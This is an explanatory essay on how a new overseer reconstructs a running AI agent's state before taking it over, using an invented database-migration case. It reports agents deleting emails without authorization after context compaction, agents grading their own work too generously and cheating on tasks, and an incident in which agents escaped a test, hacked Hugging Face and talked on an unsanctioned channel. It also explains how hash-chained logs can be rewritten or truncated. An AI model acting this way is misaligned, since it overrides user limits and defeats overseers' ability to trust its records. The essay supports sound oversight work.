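# Reconstructing the State of a Running AI Agent Before Taking Over Its Supervision

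## Taking over an AI agent in the middle of its work

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on computer systems as well as answer questions. Some agents now work for days, and in that time their supervisor may change jobs, go on leave or pass the problem to someone who has seen none of the agent's work. To decide sensibly whether to correct the agent, stop it or leave it alone, the new supervisor first has to reconstruct its state, which means working out from records and the affected systems what the agent has changed, what it has begun and what will happen next. Engineers have long done something similar for crashed programs, and nurses and control-room operators do it at every change of shift.

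### The migration run

An invented case, the migration run, shows the difficulty. A software company wants to move 40 customer databases from an old host (a rented set of servers) to a new one. On a Monday, an engineer gives the job to an agent, which must copy each database, check the copy and point the customer's application at the new address.

It is Saturday, day six. The agent has marked 31 databases as done in a progress file, and two subagents it started are copying databases 32 and 33. The old host's scheduler will start a job named "cleanup" at two o'clock tonight. The engineer left the company on Friday. In her one-line handover note, she wrote that the agent is moving the databases and should finish early next week. This afternoon a colleague logs in and takes charge.

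Part of the trouble is that nothing here looks wrong. "Cleanup" might delete some temporary files, or it might also delete the old databases, which are the only way to recover if one of the 31 copies turns out to be bad. The colleague has about ten hours to find out what the cleanup will delete.

Six days is a realistic length for an ambitious run in late 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 directed 1,000 agents that wrote, tested and debugged a prototype operating system around the clock for eight days. A person set the task and took no further part, according to CNews' *Нейросеть за одну неделю без помощи человека создала полноценную рабочую ОС. Видео* (2026), a Russian trade-press report.

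Most agent work is far shorter. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers timed how long the coding agent Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or meets an interruption from its user. The median was about 45 seconds. Even the 99.9th percentile was only a little over 45 minutes that January. OpenAI's staff lean on agents much harder: Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that on June 11 the median employee had Codex, the company's agent, running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which is possible only because several agents run at once. (One much-quoted number does not belong in this comparison. The "time horizon" in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the time a human expert needs for a task that an agent can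 complete half the time. It measures difficulty, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explicitly denies that it measures how long agents can act alone.)

Takeovers of multi-day runs concern a small share of agent use, but probably the share with the most at stake. The amount of agent work running per person is also growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. When an employee leaves such an organisation midweek, a lot of agent work is still running.

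### What a long run is made of

There is no settled definition of an agent, as Anthropic acknowledges, but its own definition is based on tools. An agent can run code, call outside services and send messages to other agents. An agent's model only takes in text and produces text. The rest of the agent is ordinary code, called the harness, which builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and stores its history.

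In one step of the migration run, the harness assembles a prompt from the engineer's instructions, the recent history and the last tool's output, and sends it to the model. The model might reply with some reasoning and a tool call, such as a command that counts the customer records on both hosts. The harness runs the command, adds the two counts to the history and calls the model again. This cycle repeats thousands of times over six days.

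The working context is the text available to the model at its next step. The transcript is the stored sequence of the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The two are nearly the same on Monday morning, but by Saturday they differ greatly because the harness has dropped older material from the working context or replaced it with a shorter summary (engineers call this compaction). The colleague may therefore read a warning in Tuesday's transcript that is no longer in the agent's working context, and may not have found a summary that the agent is acting on.

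A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. It has its own working context and transcript, and sometimes its own schedule. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* describes a hosting platform where each subagent keeps its own data and schedules, and the parent can sleep while the subagent works. The migration run therefore has at least three transcripts, and more if there were earlier subagents. A patient colleague could open them all, but nobody will open every transcript from a team like the one in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), in which 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

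Long runs also break up over time into sessions, each a stretch of work with one working context. Six days of work will not fit into one session. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) points out that even a context of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read) fills up, and that models get worse at their work well before the limit. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks too early as its context ran out, so engineers made the harness clear the context and start afresh. Runs are also split because agents spend most of their time waiting for a tool, a reply or an approval, and keeping a server busy meanwhile costs money. Cloudflare describes an agent as existing continuously but running intermittently. Its platform puts the agent to sleep and wakes it when a web request, an email or a scheduled alarm arrives.

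A new session starts without the context of earlier ones. Osmani quotes Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The usual solution is to keep the memory in files. In an early Anthropic harness, one agent broke the specification into a task list. A coding agent then took the tasks one at a time and, according to Anthropic, left written material that carried the context to the next session. The crudest version is a short script that programmers call the Ralph loop. It picks the next unfinished task, builds a prompt, calls the agent, runs tests, adds a line to a progress file, updates the task list and repeats.

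By Saturday, the agent has already handed over the migration run many times, always to another session of itself, so the colleague can expect to find a task list, a progress file and some notes. But the agent wrote those notes for a successor with the same instructions and the same job, which was to get on with database 32. The notes may not include what a person needs to find out whether database 17 really works.

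### Three questions for the newcomer

An overseer is the person or program responsible for watching an agent and able to correct or stop it. A takeover is the moment at which a new overseer becomes responsible for an agent already at work. The agent need not pause for this, or even receive word of it. Responsibility can pass with one message or one change of permissions, while the knowledge that ought to go with it takes hours or days to rebuild. What the new overseer has to rebuild comes down to three questions:

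1. What has the agent done?
2. What is it in the middle of?
3. What will it do next?

The 31 marks in the progress file give the agent's own answer to the first question, and Osmani notes that models tend to grade their own work too generously. The marks are also incomplete. To move a database, the agent may have created accounts, opened a firewall or written to a customer, and a list of finished databases would include none of that. Some of these actions can't be undone. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, a run of 5,000 tool calls would contain 40 irreversible actions. The true number for a database migration could be well above or below that, because the 0.8% is an average over very different kinds of work and rests on a model's classification of each call.

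The second question is about actions that have begun but whose outcome is still unknown. Databases 32 and 33 are the obvious ones, but the colleague also has to interpret silence. Suppose the main agent has produced no output for three hours. It may be waiting for an answer, an approval or a command that is still running, which are the first things to check in Visual Studio Code's *Get an agent back on track*, a guide for users of Microsoft's code editor. It may also be asleep until an alarm wakes it, or it may have stopped. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says that on long tasks the model sometimes ends its turn with work still to do, either closing with a list of what remains or giving up at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. These cases can look identical from outside. Telling the agent to continue would be right if it has given up at a timeout, but if it is waiting for the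 two subagents, the same message might start a second copy of database 32 on top of the first.

The colleague can read some of what the agent will do next, but can only predict the rest. The cleanup job is a script scheduled for two o'clock, and it will run even if the agent is stopped, because it doesn't need another call to the model. The model won't decide what to do about database 34, or about a copy that fails its check, until the harness calls it. The task list and the agent's recent reasoning are evidence of what it will decide, sometimes good evidence, but the model can depart from both.

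In the migration run, it would be a mistake to start with the questions about the past, because checking 31 databases properly could take the whole weekend and the job runs tonight.

### How takeover differs from monitoring, debugging and forensics

Three established activities resemble this one closely enough to lend it methods. None of them quite fits.

Someone who monitors an agent continuously has been there from the start. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had stopped checking every action and stepped in when something looked wrong, which they could recognize only because they knew what was supposed to happen. The Visual Studio Code guide,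 written for a user who is already present, assumes the same knowledge when it advises finding the earliest point where the work diverged "from your intent". The colleague can't make that comparison because the engineer who had the intent has left.

The engineer has probably also left traces in the run that look like the agent's own choices. OpenAI reports that more than half of its successful research tasks of four to eight hours (in human working time) needed at least one human intervention. People most often interrupt Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction. Over five days, the engineer may well have told the agent to skip a table, or repaired a database by hand. The transcript will show anything she did in the chat, but a repair she typed directly into the new host will look like unexplained data to her colleague.

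Debugging is different because it aims to repair a program. A programmer can usually crash the program and rerun it with more logging until they find the fault. The colleague wants 40 customers to have working databases by next week, and rerunning the agent on live systems would mean doing the migration again. The agent may also have no fault, but its overseer still needs to know what it is doing.

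Forensics uses the most similar method, since it also reconstructs events from records that someone else left. But a forensic examiner arrives after the process has ended, so the evidence stays the same however long the examination takes. In a takeover, the agent keeps acting, and keeps writing to the files, while the colleague is trying to read them. Pausing everything would give the colleague more time but leave databases 32 and 33 half copied.

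The new overseer may come from outside the organization that runs the agent and lack access to its systems. One such overseer is an incident responder who meets the agent as an intruder. *Rogue AI Agent Escaped Its Test and Hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI Reveals* (Pandey, 2026) recounts how this happened to Hugging Face's security team in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the company's systems. Such a responder can block the agent's access but may be unable to see its instructions or reasoning. An outside investigator, such as one from a regulator, may be fully entitled to the records but still depend on others to produce them. The model's supplier cannot always help. Anthropic, for example, says it cannot reliably tell which of the separate requests to its public interface belong to the same session of a customer's agent.

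Another AI may also take over, and it can read six days of transcripts far faster than any person. But like every new session, it starts with no knowledge of the work. If the engineer fixed a database by hand and told no one, neither the AI nor the colleague would know about the fix.

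## What the state of a running agent consists of

The colleague who takes over the migration run can open a task list, a progress file and at least three transcripts and still not know what will happen at two o'clock, because some of the run's state is not in any of those files.

### A definition

The state of a system at a given moment is the information that, together with whatever inputs arrive later, fixes the probabilities of what happens next. As a formula:

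P(future | state, later inputs, past) = P(future | state, later inputs)

The bar means "given". Someone who has the whole state can't improve a forecast by also learning how the run got there. The formula uses probabilities because a language model usually generates text partly at random, so two runs in the same state may still take different next steps.

Something therefore belongs to the state if changing it alone would change the probability of any later event. The script behind the cleanup job is part of the state, since editing it at midnight would change what happens at two. The order in which the agent copied databases 4 and 5 probably isn't.

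State is therefore different from history, and an overseer needs some of both. The engineer's reason for skipping a table may have no further effect, but the colleague may still have to explain it to a customer.

An overseer can choose where to draw the system's boundary. If the system includes only the agent, tonight's cleanup is a future input, like an email from a customer, but if it also includes the old host, the cleanup is already part of the state. The overseer should draw the boundary widely enough to include everything already set in motion, because there may still be time to stop it.

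### An inventory

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) sorts what an agent reads and writes into four stores. The working context, as the paper defines it, includes the cached computations for the prompt on the model's server. Session history is the paper's term for a run's transcript. Persistent memory holds notes that outlast a run, such as facts and procedures. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, which here means two hosts and 40 databases.

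The harness also has to keep control state, such as the approvals now in force, somewhere the agent can't write. The agent can alter its environment and memory, and a rollback (a return to an earlier point in the run) removes part of the session history. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which an agent that retried a step, or resumed after a crash, could use a single approval several times. The fix was to keep a persistent count of how many times each approval had been used.

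The model remembers nothing between calls. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* explains that the caller has to supply the complete message history with every request. This helps an overseer, because the model has no private memory beyond what it is sent. Slack's own agents, which investigate security alerts, pass on a journal of decisions and open questions, a review that scores each finding for credibility, and a timeline, instead of their message history. A new overseer could read the same records, though some of what agents report is wrong. Of 170,000 findings that a reviewing agent scored, slightly over a quarter fell below "plausible".

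Other working contexts are harder to read. When OpenAI's service compacts a conversation, it returns an encrypted item that OpenAI's documentation calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". xAI's *Advanced API Usage* likewise tells developers to pass the compacted item back unchanged and not parse it. If the migration agent uses such a service, part of its working context may be stored on the company's own disks in a form the colleague can't read.

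The four stores also make it easy to overlook things. A timer or a queued task could count as "environment", but an overseer who thinks of the environment as databases won't look for timers. On Cloudflare's platform, a stored schedule survives a restart, but an ordinary timer in the program's memory is lost when the program stops. The top-level agent holds the alarm for all its subagents, so an alarm on the main agent may belong to a subagent that nobody has looked at. Cloudflare's sample code for a months-long project includes a nightly "housekeeping" job that deletes the records of finished workflows more than a week old, which a new overseer might well want.

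Work may also be under way on an outside service. For example, an agent can start a 20-minute software test there, save the job number, give the service an address to send the result to, and go to sleep. Nothing in the agent is running while it sleeps, but the result will wake it.

The state also includes the model version and settings, because the same text produces different behaviour in a different model. Which model writes the summaries can matter too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reproducing the code of research papers. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, took over the summarizing, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before.

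For the migration run, the whole inventory might look like this on Saturday afternoon:

| Part of the state | In the migration run | Where the colleague can look |
|---|---|---|
| Working context | Instructions, latest summary, recent tool results | The next prompt, as the harness builds it |
| Session history | Transcripts of the main agent and its subagents | The harness's storage |
| Persistent memory | Notes on the old host's quirks | Memory files |
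| Environment | Both hosts, 40 databases, the progress file | The hosts themselves |
| Control state | Approval to switch customers to new addresses | The harness's own records |
| Timers and queues | Cleanup at two o'clock | Schedulers on both hosts and in the harness |
| Subagents and outside jobs | Copies of databases 32 and 33 | Subagent transcripts, lists of running processes |
| Credentials | Passwords for both hosts | The company's access system |
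| Model and settings | Model version, choice of summarizer | The harness's configuration |

An overseer would naturally call only two or three of these rows the agent's memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, takes a similarly broad view of state. It treats a trigger as a piece of state that needs its own authority, since an action that someone authorized last week may not be permitted today. In this case, the engineer who has left may have authorized the cleanup.

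### Two runs with the same logs

Control theory has a name for the colleague's difficulty. A system is observable if its inputs and outputs over some period are enough to work out its state. Rudolf Kalman introduced the idea around 1960 for linear systems, which in the simplest case follow two equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t)  and  y(t) = C x(t)

Here x is the list of n numbers that make up the state, and y is what the instruments record. The matrix A carries the state forward one step, and C picks out the recorded part. The system is observable exactly when the matrix made by stacking C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, which means that successive readings give n independent equations for the n unknowns.

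For example, the state of a train moving at constant speed is its position and its speed. If the log contains positions, the stacked rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have rank 2, and two readings are enough to work out the speed. If the log contains only speeds, the rows are (0, 1) and (0, 1), which have rank 1, and no number of readings, however accurate, would reveal the train's position.

An agent can fail in the same way, though it isn't a linear system and has no such matrix. Suppose there are two versions of the migration run. In both, the agent ran a setup script on Monday that the engineer had supplied, and the log contains the command and the reply "OK". The script scheduled a job named "cleanup" for tonight, which deletes temporary files in run A but also deletes the old databases in run B. Every prompt, tool call and result in the two logs is identical, so the colleague can't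 tell from the log which run this is.

Waiting for more readings can make sense with a train, but here the logs may stay identical even after two o'clock, until somebody needs one of the old databases and finds it gone.

Engineers usually solve this problem by adding another sensor. The colleague can do the equivalent by opening the cleanup script on the old host, which should take a few minutes. The colleague only needs to distinguish between states that call for different decisions, as A and B do, and doesn't have to reconstruct the whole state, which would include every byte of 40 databases.

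Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a session as an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, from which "a whole run can be reconstructed". Such a log can plausibly reconstruct the history of the agent's calls, but it can't reconstruct the state in the sense used here, because runs A and B would have the same session log.

A model's output can also fail to show what is in its prompt. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the observability test to language models with a hidden part, such as a system prompt that the observer can't see. For GPT-2, more than 30% of the distinct hidden trajectories led to the same text, even over 100 outputs. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the percentage probably doesn't apply to current models. They still present the same difficulty, since an agent with a dangerous instruction may write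 the same things as one without it until the instruction becomes relevant.

### What compaction loses

State also changes as the harness moves it between stores. Shah and Kathrotia describe three ways this can go wrong. A transfer can let in unchecked content, such as an instruction an attacker planted on a web page. It can restore an earlier state incompletely, for instance by leaving an old cache on the model's server. Or it can rewrite content and lose some of it. The last deserves the most attention in a takeover because it happens in ordinary runs, without an attacker or a crash.

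Compaction is the most common kind of rewriting. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives a general reason why it loses information: the agent commits to a summary before it sees the next question, so it can't fit the summary to that question. The next compaction starts from that summary and can only discard more.

It is less clear how much gets lost. Shah and Kathrotia cite a finding from *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that an average of 17% of user constraints survive compaction. These constraints are instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm", which limit how an agent does its task without changing the task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues wrote 15 of them and inserted each into 50 long histories in each of three settings (chat, tool use and online research). Several compactors then shortened the histories, most of which were about 100,000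 tokens long, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each constraint was still there.

The 17% is an average of very different results. A method that keeps only the last five turns preserved almost none of the constraints, as expected when the constraint is at the top. GPT-5.4-mini preserved between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. The chat histories, where retention was worst, were artificial. Each consisted of well over a hundred separate conversations joined end to end, so a single constraint near the beginning probably looked like a leftover from another subject. But the artificial histories don't fully explain the losses, because no compactor kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that people had written into real software issues.

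Salle and colleagues found much smaller losses in real use. They extracted 269 constraints from 44 sessions between people and Claude Code in which the harness had compacted the context at least once. The next summary preserved 81% of them (about 75% with a second judging model).

For a coding agent in late 2026, the 81% is probably the better guide. It should not reassure an overseer much, because summaries dropped 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, compared with only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summarizing model keeps what is needed to continue the task, which rarely includes prohibitions. An agent can often recover a forgotten feature from its own files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the old host" may not be recorded anywhere else.

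The losses also grow with repeated summarizing. In another of their tests, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating. The first summary had lost about one rule on average and the tenth nearly two, although the summarizing prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Some agents cheated, but the cheating began before the first compaction, so the lost rules don't explain it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted early and often or late and rarely. An overseer who judged the migration by its rate of progress would therefore have no reason to suspect that a rule was missing.

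The harness is also unlikely to report a faulty compaction. Of the coding agents whose source code *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares, only Gemini CLI checks its own compaction.

### An instruction that survives only in the transcript

Suppose the warning in Tuesday's transcript is a message from the engineer telling the agent not to delete anything on the old host until she signs off. The message is still in the transcript, but a later summary omits it. Is the message part of the agent's state?

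The stored message is still part of the agent's state if removing it from the transcript would change the probability of anything that happens next. If the harness never reloads old parts of the transcript and nobody else reads them, removing the message changes nothing, so it is only part of the history. The subagents copying databases 32 and 33 may never have received it. If they started after the summary dropped the message, the main agent no longer had it to pass on.

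Two complications can change the answer. First, the agent may be able to search its old transcripts and might find the message there. Salle and colleagues tested this by having the harness save the full history to a file before each compaction and give the file's location in the summary. No model's task scores clearly improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on the research papers. Task scores are a poor measure of whether agents recovered lost rules, but the result gives little reason to count on an agent looking things up. Second, the instruction may have had effects that remain after its wording is lost. If the agent responded on Tuesday by removing its own permission to delete, that restriction still works and is part of the state.

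An agent may violate an instruction if the summary made during compaction leaves it out. In an experiment, Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete from an inbox and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction.

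The researchers then restated the constraint in the first message after compaction, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In at least one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, and a reminder added after such a summary conflicts with it. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, so the rates may be much lower for the best current models. Even so, if the colleague pastes Tuesday's message back into the chat, the agent may not return to its Tuesday state.

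The engineer's instruction still matters to the colleague who has inherited her responsibilities, so somebody has to find it. Wang and colleagues propose having a small model read only the user's messages, pick out the constraints and keep them in a separate list, which the harness attaches to every summary. This preserved over 90% of the constraints in all three settings. Such a list would also be one of the first things worth reading in a takeover, though it would miss anything the engineer told the agent's other users in person.

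### Memories that lose their source

Compaction can remove an instruction. Writing to persistent memory can create one that nobody gave.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs of histories from customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecom companies. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, while in the other it came from a source that gave the agent no right to act on it, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. The researchers then turned the histories into stored memories using seven memory-writing methods, each combined with seven models. They call this step consolidation, a term that here includes both the first writing of memories and any merging.

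In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one memory had more authority than its source allowed. The other combination stored none of its 350 claims. Shah and Kathrotia cite the 48-of-49 figure, which is correct but easy to misread, because it counts combinations with even one such memory. On average, 17.8% of the claims from unauthorized sources gained authority when stored, 8.2% were stored with their limits intact, and 74% were not stored. About two in three stored claims had therefore lost their limits, which is a bad rate for anyone who has to rely on a memory file.

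When Zhan and colleagues gave agents a memory without its source, the agents carried out the related action in 50.3% of cases where the user had not authorized it and 49.4% of cases where the user had, so they effectively could not tell the two apart. Mentioning the source in the memory's wording reduced the rate of unauthorized actions only to 40.5%. A separate label for the memory's authority worked far better. In a test of one complete system, automatically assigned labels cut unauthorized actions from 59 in 350 to none, and the agent completed as many legitimate tasks as before.

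On Wednesday of the migration run, the agent might have read a hosting company's help page that recommends deleting old databases once the copies pass a check. Its memory file might now contain the line "Delete old databases after copy check passes." The colleague could easily mistake that line for the engineer's decision, and so could the agent in its next session.

Tracing that line to its source is a small audit, and undoing whatever the agent did because of it would be a rollback. Ding and colleagues argue that the two tend to fail together, because both depend on information that has to exist before anything goes wrong. In their scheme, a full record of one item of state has eight fields:

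- its content
- the authority behind it
- the users and tasks it applies to
- whether it may change
- the chain of sources it came from
- links to the decisions it influenced
- its type, such as evidence, preference or commitment
- its time

Most memory systems explicitly represent only the content of a memory. To explain a deletion, an auditor has to trace the action back to the memory, and the memory back to the help page. Someone undoing the damage has to trace the bad memory forward to every action that relied on it. Both tasks need the same links, which the harness has to save when the agent acts.

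Of the 435 works in the survey, 88 deal with auditing and only 27 with rollback. These figures count publications, as classified in the survey, and don't show how many working systems have either ability. The 27 also overstates the work on the hardest and rarest kind of rollback, undoing an effect in the outside world, because it includes papers on correcting a stored fact and backing out of a half-finished workflow. Ding and colleagues accept that rollback matters less for short-lived state, and a wrong preference may be easy to overwrite, but a customer's only backup is not disposable.

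If the harness didn't record on Wednesday which memory led to which command, the colleague can only infer it on Saturday from the order of events in the logs.

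## What logs and audit trails can and cannot prove

Inferring causes from the order of events is risky even with good records, and the colleague doesn't yet know how good the migration run's records are. The kind of record also matters, and engineers use "log", "trace" and "audit trail" loosely, sometimes for the same file.

### One action in five kinds of record

On Wednesday afternoon, the agent switched customer 17's application to the new host. That one action might appear in five forms:

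| Kind of record | The entry for customer 17 | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 14:07:31, switch address, customer 17, OK | Finding out when something happened |
| Trace | Step 2,214, 4.1 seconds: model call 3.2 s, tool call "switch address" 0.9 s | Finding the slow or failing part |
| Event journal | Event 8,812: customer 17's address changed from old host to new host | Rebuilding the state at a given time |
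| Audit trail | 14:07:31, migration agent, acting for the engineer under approval 6 (use 17 of 40), switched customer 17; previous hash 9c1e…, this hash 4b7a… | Showing an outsider who acted and on whose authority |
| Provenance record | Switch of customer 17 ← copy check 17 ← record counts from both hosts; approval 6 ← engineer's message, Monday 09:12 | Tracing an action back to the information behind it |

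A log is a time-ordered record of events that a system writes as it runs. A trace divides the work into timed operations called spans, which can be nested. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, has conventions for generative AI. Shah and Kathrotia compared these conventions with the records they think an auditor needs. They found timestamps, component roles and tool-call identifiers in the conventions, but not how trustworthy each input was, which user constraints a summary had dropped, or how many times the agent had used an approval.

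An event journal contains every change of state in order, so software can rebuild a past state by reapplying the changes. Software couldn't do this with the trace in the table, because it gives the duration of the switch but not the old and new addresses.

An audit trail is for a reader who has no particular reason to trust the company. It has to show under whose authority the agent acted and let the reader check that nobody has changed the entry since, and a file named "audit.log" may not do either.

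A provenance record consists of links, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole run as a graph of them. The graph has no link for "came after", since one step can follow another without depending on it. The paper also distinguishes influence from support. The result of copy check 17 influenced the agent's decision to switch the customer, but if the check only compared the number of records on each host, it gave the decision little support. The colleague can't learn from a link in the graph whether the agent was right to rely on the check.

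### Four properties of a record

Suppose the audit trail contains the entry "copy check, database 17: passed". Before relying on it, the colleague would want it to have four properties:

- Integrity: nobody has altered the entry since its writer stored it. This fails if someone later changes "failed" to "passed".
- Completeness: nothing that belongs in the record is missing. This fails if the check ran three times and only the third result got an entry.
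- Authenticity: the entry comes from the writer it names. This fails if a subagent wrote it under the main agent's name.
- Truth: the event happened as described. This fails if the checking script printed "passed" without comparing anything.

A record can be accurate, complete or protected from tampering without having the other two properties. An unsigned text file that anyone could edit may still be accurate, and a well-protected log may be missing half the run.

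A log can lose records without anyone tampering with it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured losses when several programs wrote to one shared log at the same time. With two writers, 9.66% of records disappeared without an error message, and with eight writers, 31.32% did. Software that read the log also skipped damaged lines silently unless it counted them separately. These rates come from one system and should not be applied to others, but the colleague should expect gaps if the three agents working on Saturday's migration run all append to the same file without taking turns.

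Authenticity can also fail for ordinary reasons. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine notes that agents are hard to identify when they work through shared accounts or borrowed user credentials. If the migration agent logs in to the new host as the engineer, the host's log will list both the agent's commands and any repair she typed herself under her name. Even with a complete record of the week's commands, the colleague could not tell which ones came from a person.

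### How a hash chain works

The usual protection for integrity is a hash chain, which ties every record to the one before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, || joins two pieces of data, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing one letter of the input changes the number unpredictably, and cryptographers design such functions so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same number. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0.

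If someone changes record 500 in a chain of 1,000 records from "failed" to "passed", the correct value of h_500 changes. Because each hash is an input to the next, the correct values of h_501 through h_1000 change too, for a total of 501 hashes. If the forger leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch at record 500.

But a forger who can write to the whole file can recompute all 501 hashes in well under a second on a laptop. The new chain will be internally consistent, so a reviewer can detect the forgery only by comparing its h_1000 with a copy of the original stored where the forger couldn't reach it.

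Cutting records off the end is even easier because it requires no recomputing. Deleting the last 100 of 1,000 records leaves records 1 to 900 as a valid chain. The loss goes unnoticed unless someone elsewhere holds the last hash or at least knows how many records there were.

In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which tool calls an agent may make, each log row contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. A checking tool recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break, identifying it as a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous hash or an altered row. Another function returns the latest hash so that operators can store it outside the system in a medium that accepts additions but no changes. Without that copy, the system can't detect whether someone with full privileges has rewritten the entire table.

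How often the operators store a copy also matters. If they do it every hour, a forger with full access can still rewrite up to an hour of the most recent records, which are often the ones the new overseer most needs in a takeover.

Systems with many records usually send out one hash per batch, the root of a Merkle tree. The tree combines the batch's hashes in pairs to produce new hashes, and repeats this until only the root remains. In a batch of 1,024 records, an auditor can check any one record against the root with only ten other hashes, without seeing the other 1,023 records. *Mandato* (2026), which logs every decision to allow or refuse an agent's call, has an outside service timestamp these roots. The intended version would use a service that EU law recognizes, and the law would then presume the integrity of the stamped roots.

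None of this helps with a record that was false when it was written. If the script printed "passed" without checking anything, the chain preserves "passed" just as it would a true result.

The papers differ in how openly they state their systems' limits. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which also chains an agent's records, lists completeness as a non-goal. Its system guarantees the integrity of the events it receives, but not that it receives every event. *Mandato* says that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. This can only mean that no record has disappeared since it entered the log, because an action that bypassed the logging system would leave no gap to find.

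### Who should write the record

A model is poorly suited to writing its own audit trail. Shah and Kathrotia argue that it may misreport what it read or why it acted, so the harness should write each record as the data passes through it. The harness runs the tool calls, so it can record them without relying on the model's account. It also records events as they happen, whereas a model that later summarizes its work in a progress file has only what compaction left in its context.

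*From Agent Traces to Trust* sorts provenance links in a similar way. The running software records some links directly, a person or model infers others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest, as when it cites a source. Declared links are the weakest, and they include an agent's explanation of its own reasoning. The explanation is text that the model produced, and it may not match the computation behind the action. When the migration agent writes "I switched customer 17 because the copy check passed", the colleague has good evidence that the agent wrote the sentence, but weaker evidence that the copy check was the reason for the switch.

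Like the approvals and the rest of the control state, the record must be stored where the agent can't change it. The agent has tools and perhaps administrator rights, and it might delete a log just to free disk space. A rollback could also remove any audit entries stored with the session history.

False information can enter a stored log even when the agent has no access to it. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, researchers tested a simple check that looked for provenance text in tool output. One planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to tie each result to the tool call that requested it, so that text inside the result no longer counted as evidence of the result's source.

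The harness's log can also be wrong. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that put 28 omissions and fabrications into a harness's log of its own activity. A hash chain over that log flagged none, while a separate log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The experiment is small, but the hash chain was almost certain to miss them, because a chain computed over a record with something missing is still valid. A signature or an outside copy of the last hash will also match that chain.

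The paper infers from this that the claim "the agent never exceeded its permissions" is easier to refute than to support. One authentic record of a forbidden action, together with a complete list of the permissions, is enough to refute it. To support it, the colleague needs independent records that would have shown any forbidden action. In the migration run, a single authentic record of a deletion from the old host would prove that the agent has deleted something, but ten thousand entries without a deletion would prove very little unless the old host itself logs every deletion.

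Outside records are therefore worth looking for early. The old host's records may show which account scheduled the cleanup job and where the job's file is, neither of which is in the harness's log. Such records have gaps too, for instance if an administrator turned off logging, but the gaps are unlikely to be the same.

Agents can also communicate through channels that nobody designed for it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the July 2026 incident and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. An audit trail that covered only the approved messaging tools would have missed them. Shah and Kathrotia say their own design doesn't solve the problem of unlogged side channels, or of an attacker who floods the harness with events. They also assume an honest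 harness and an operator who can't rewrite the store.

### A test with 240 runs

Even an accurate log with no missing entries may not record the kind of event that explains a failure. Shah and Kathrotia tested this by comparing records of the same runs. They built an experimental harness layer that writes a record at every transfer of state, such as reading a web page, compacting the context, storing a memory, starting a subagent or rolling back.

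Of their 240 multi-step runs, 120 were sound. These included events that might look suspicious, such as privileged actions with a proper approval. The other 120 had injected faults, 20 of each of six types:

- an instruction hidden in something the agent read, with a forged source
- a user's constraint lost during compaction
- a memory that gained authority when it was stored
- an approval used again after a rollback
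- a rollback that left old cached computations on the model's server
- a subagent that exceeded its permissions or mishandled untrusted data

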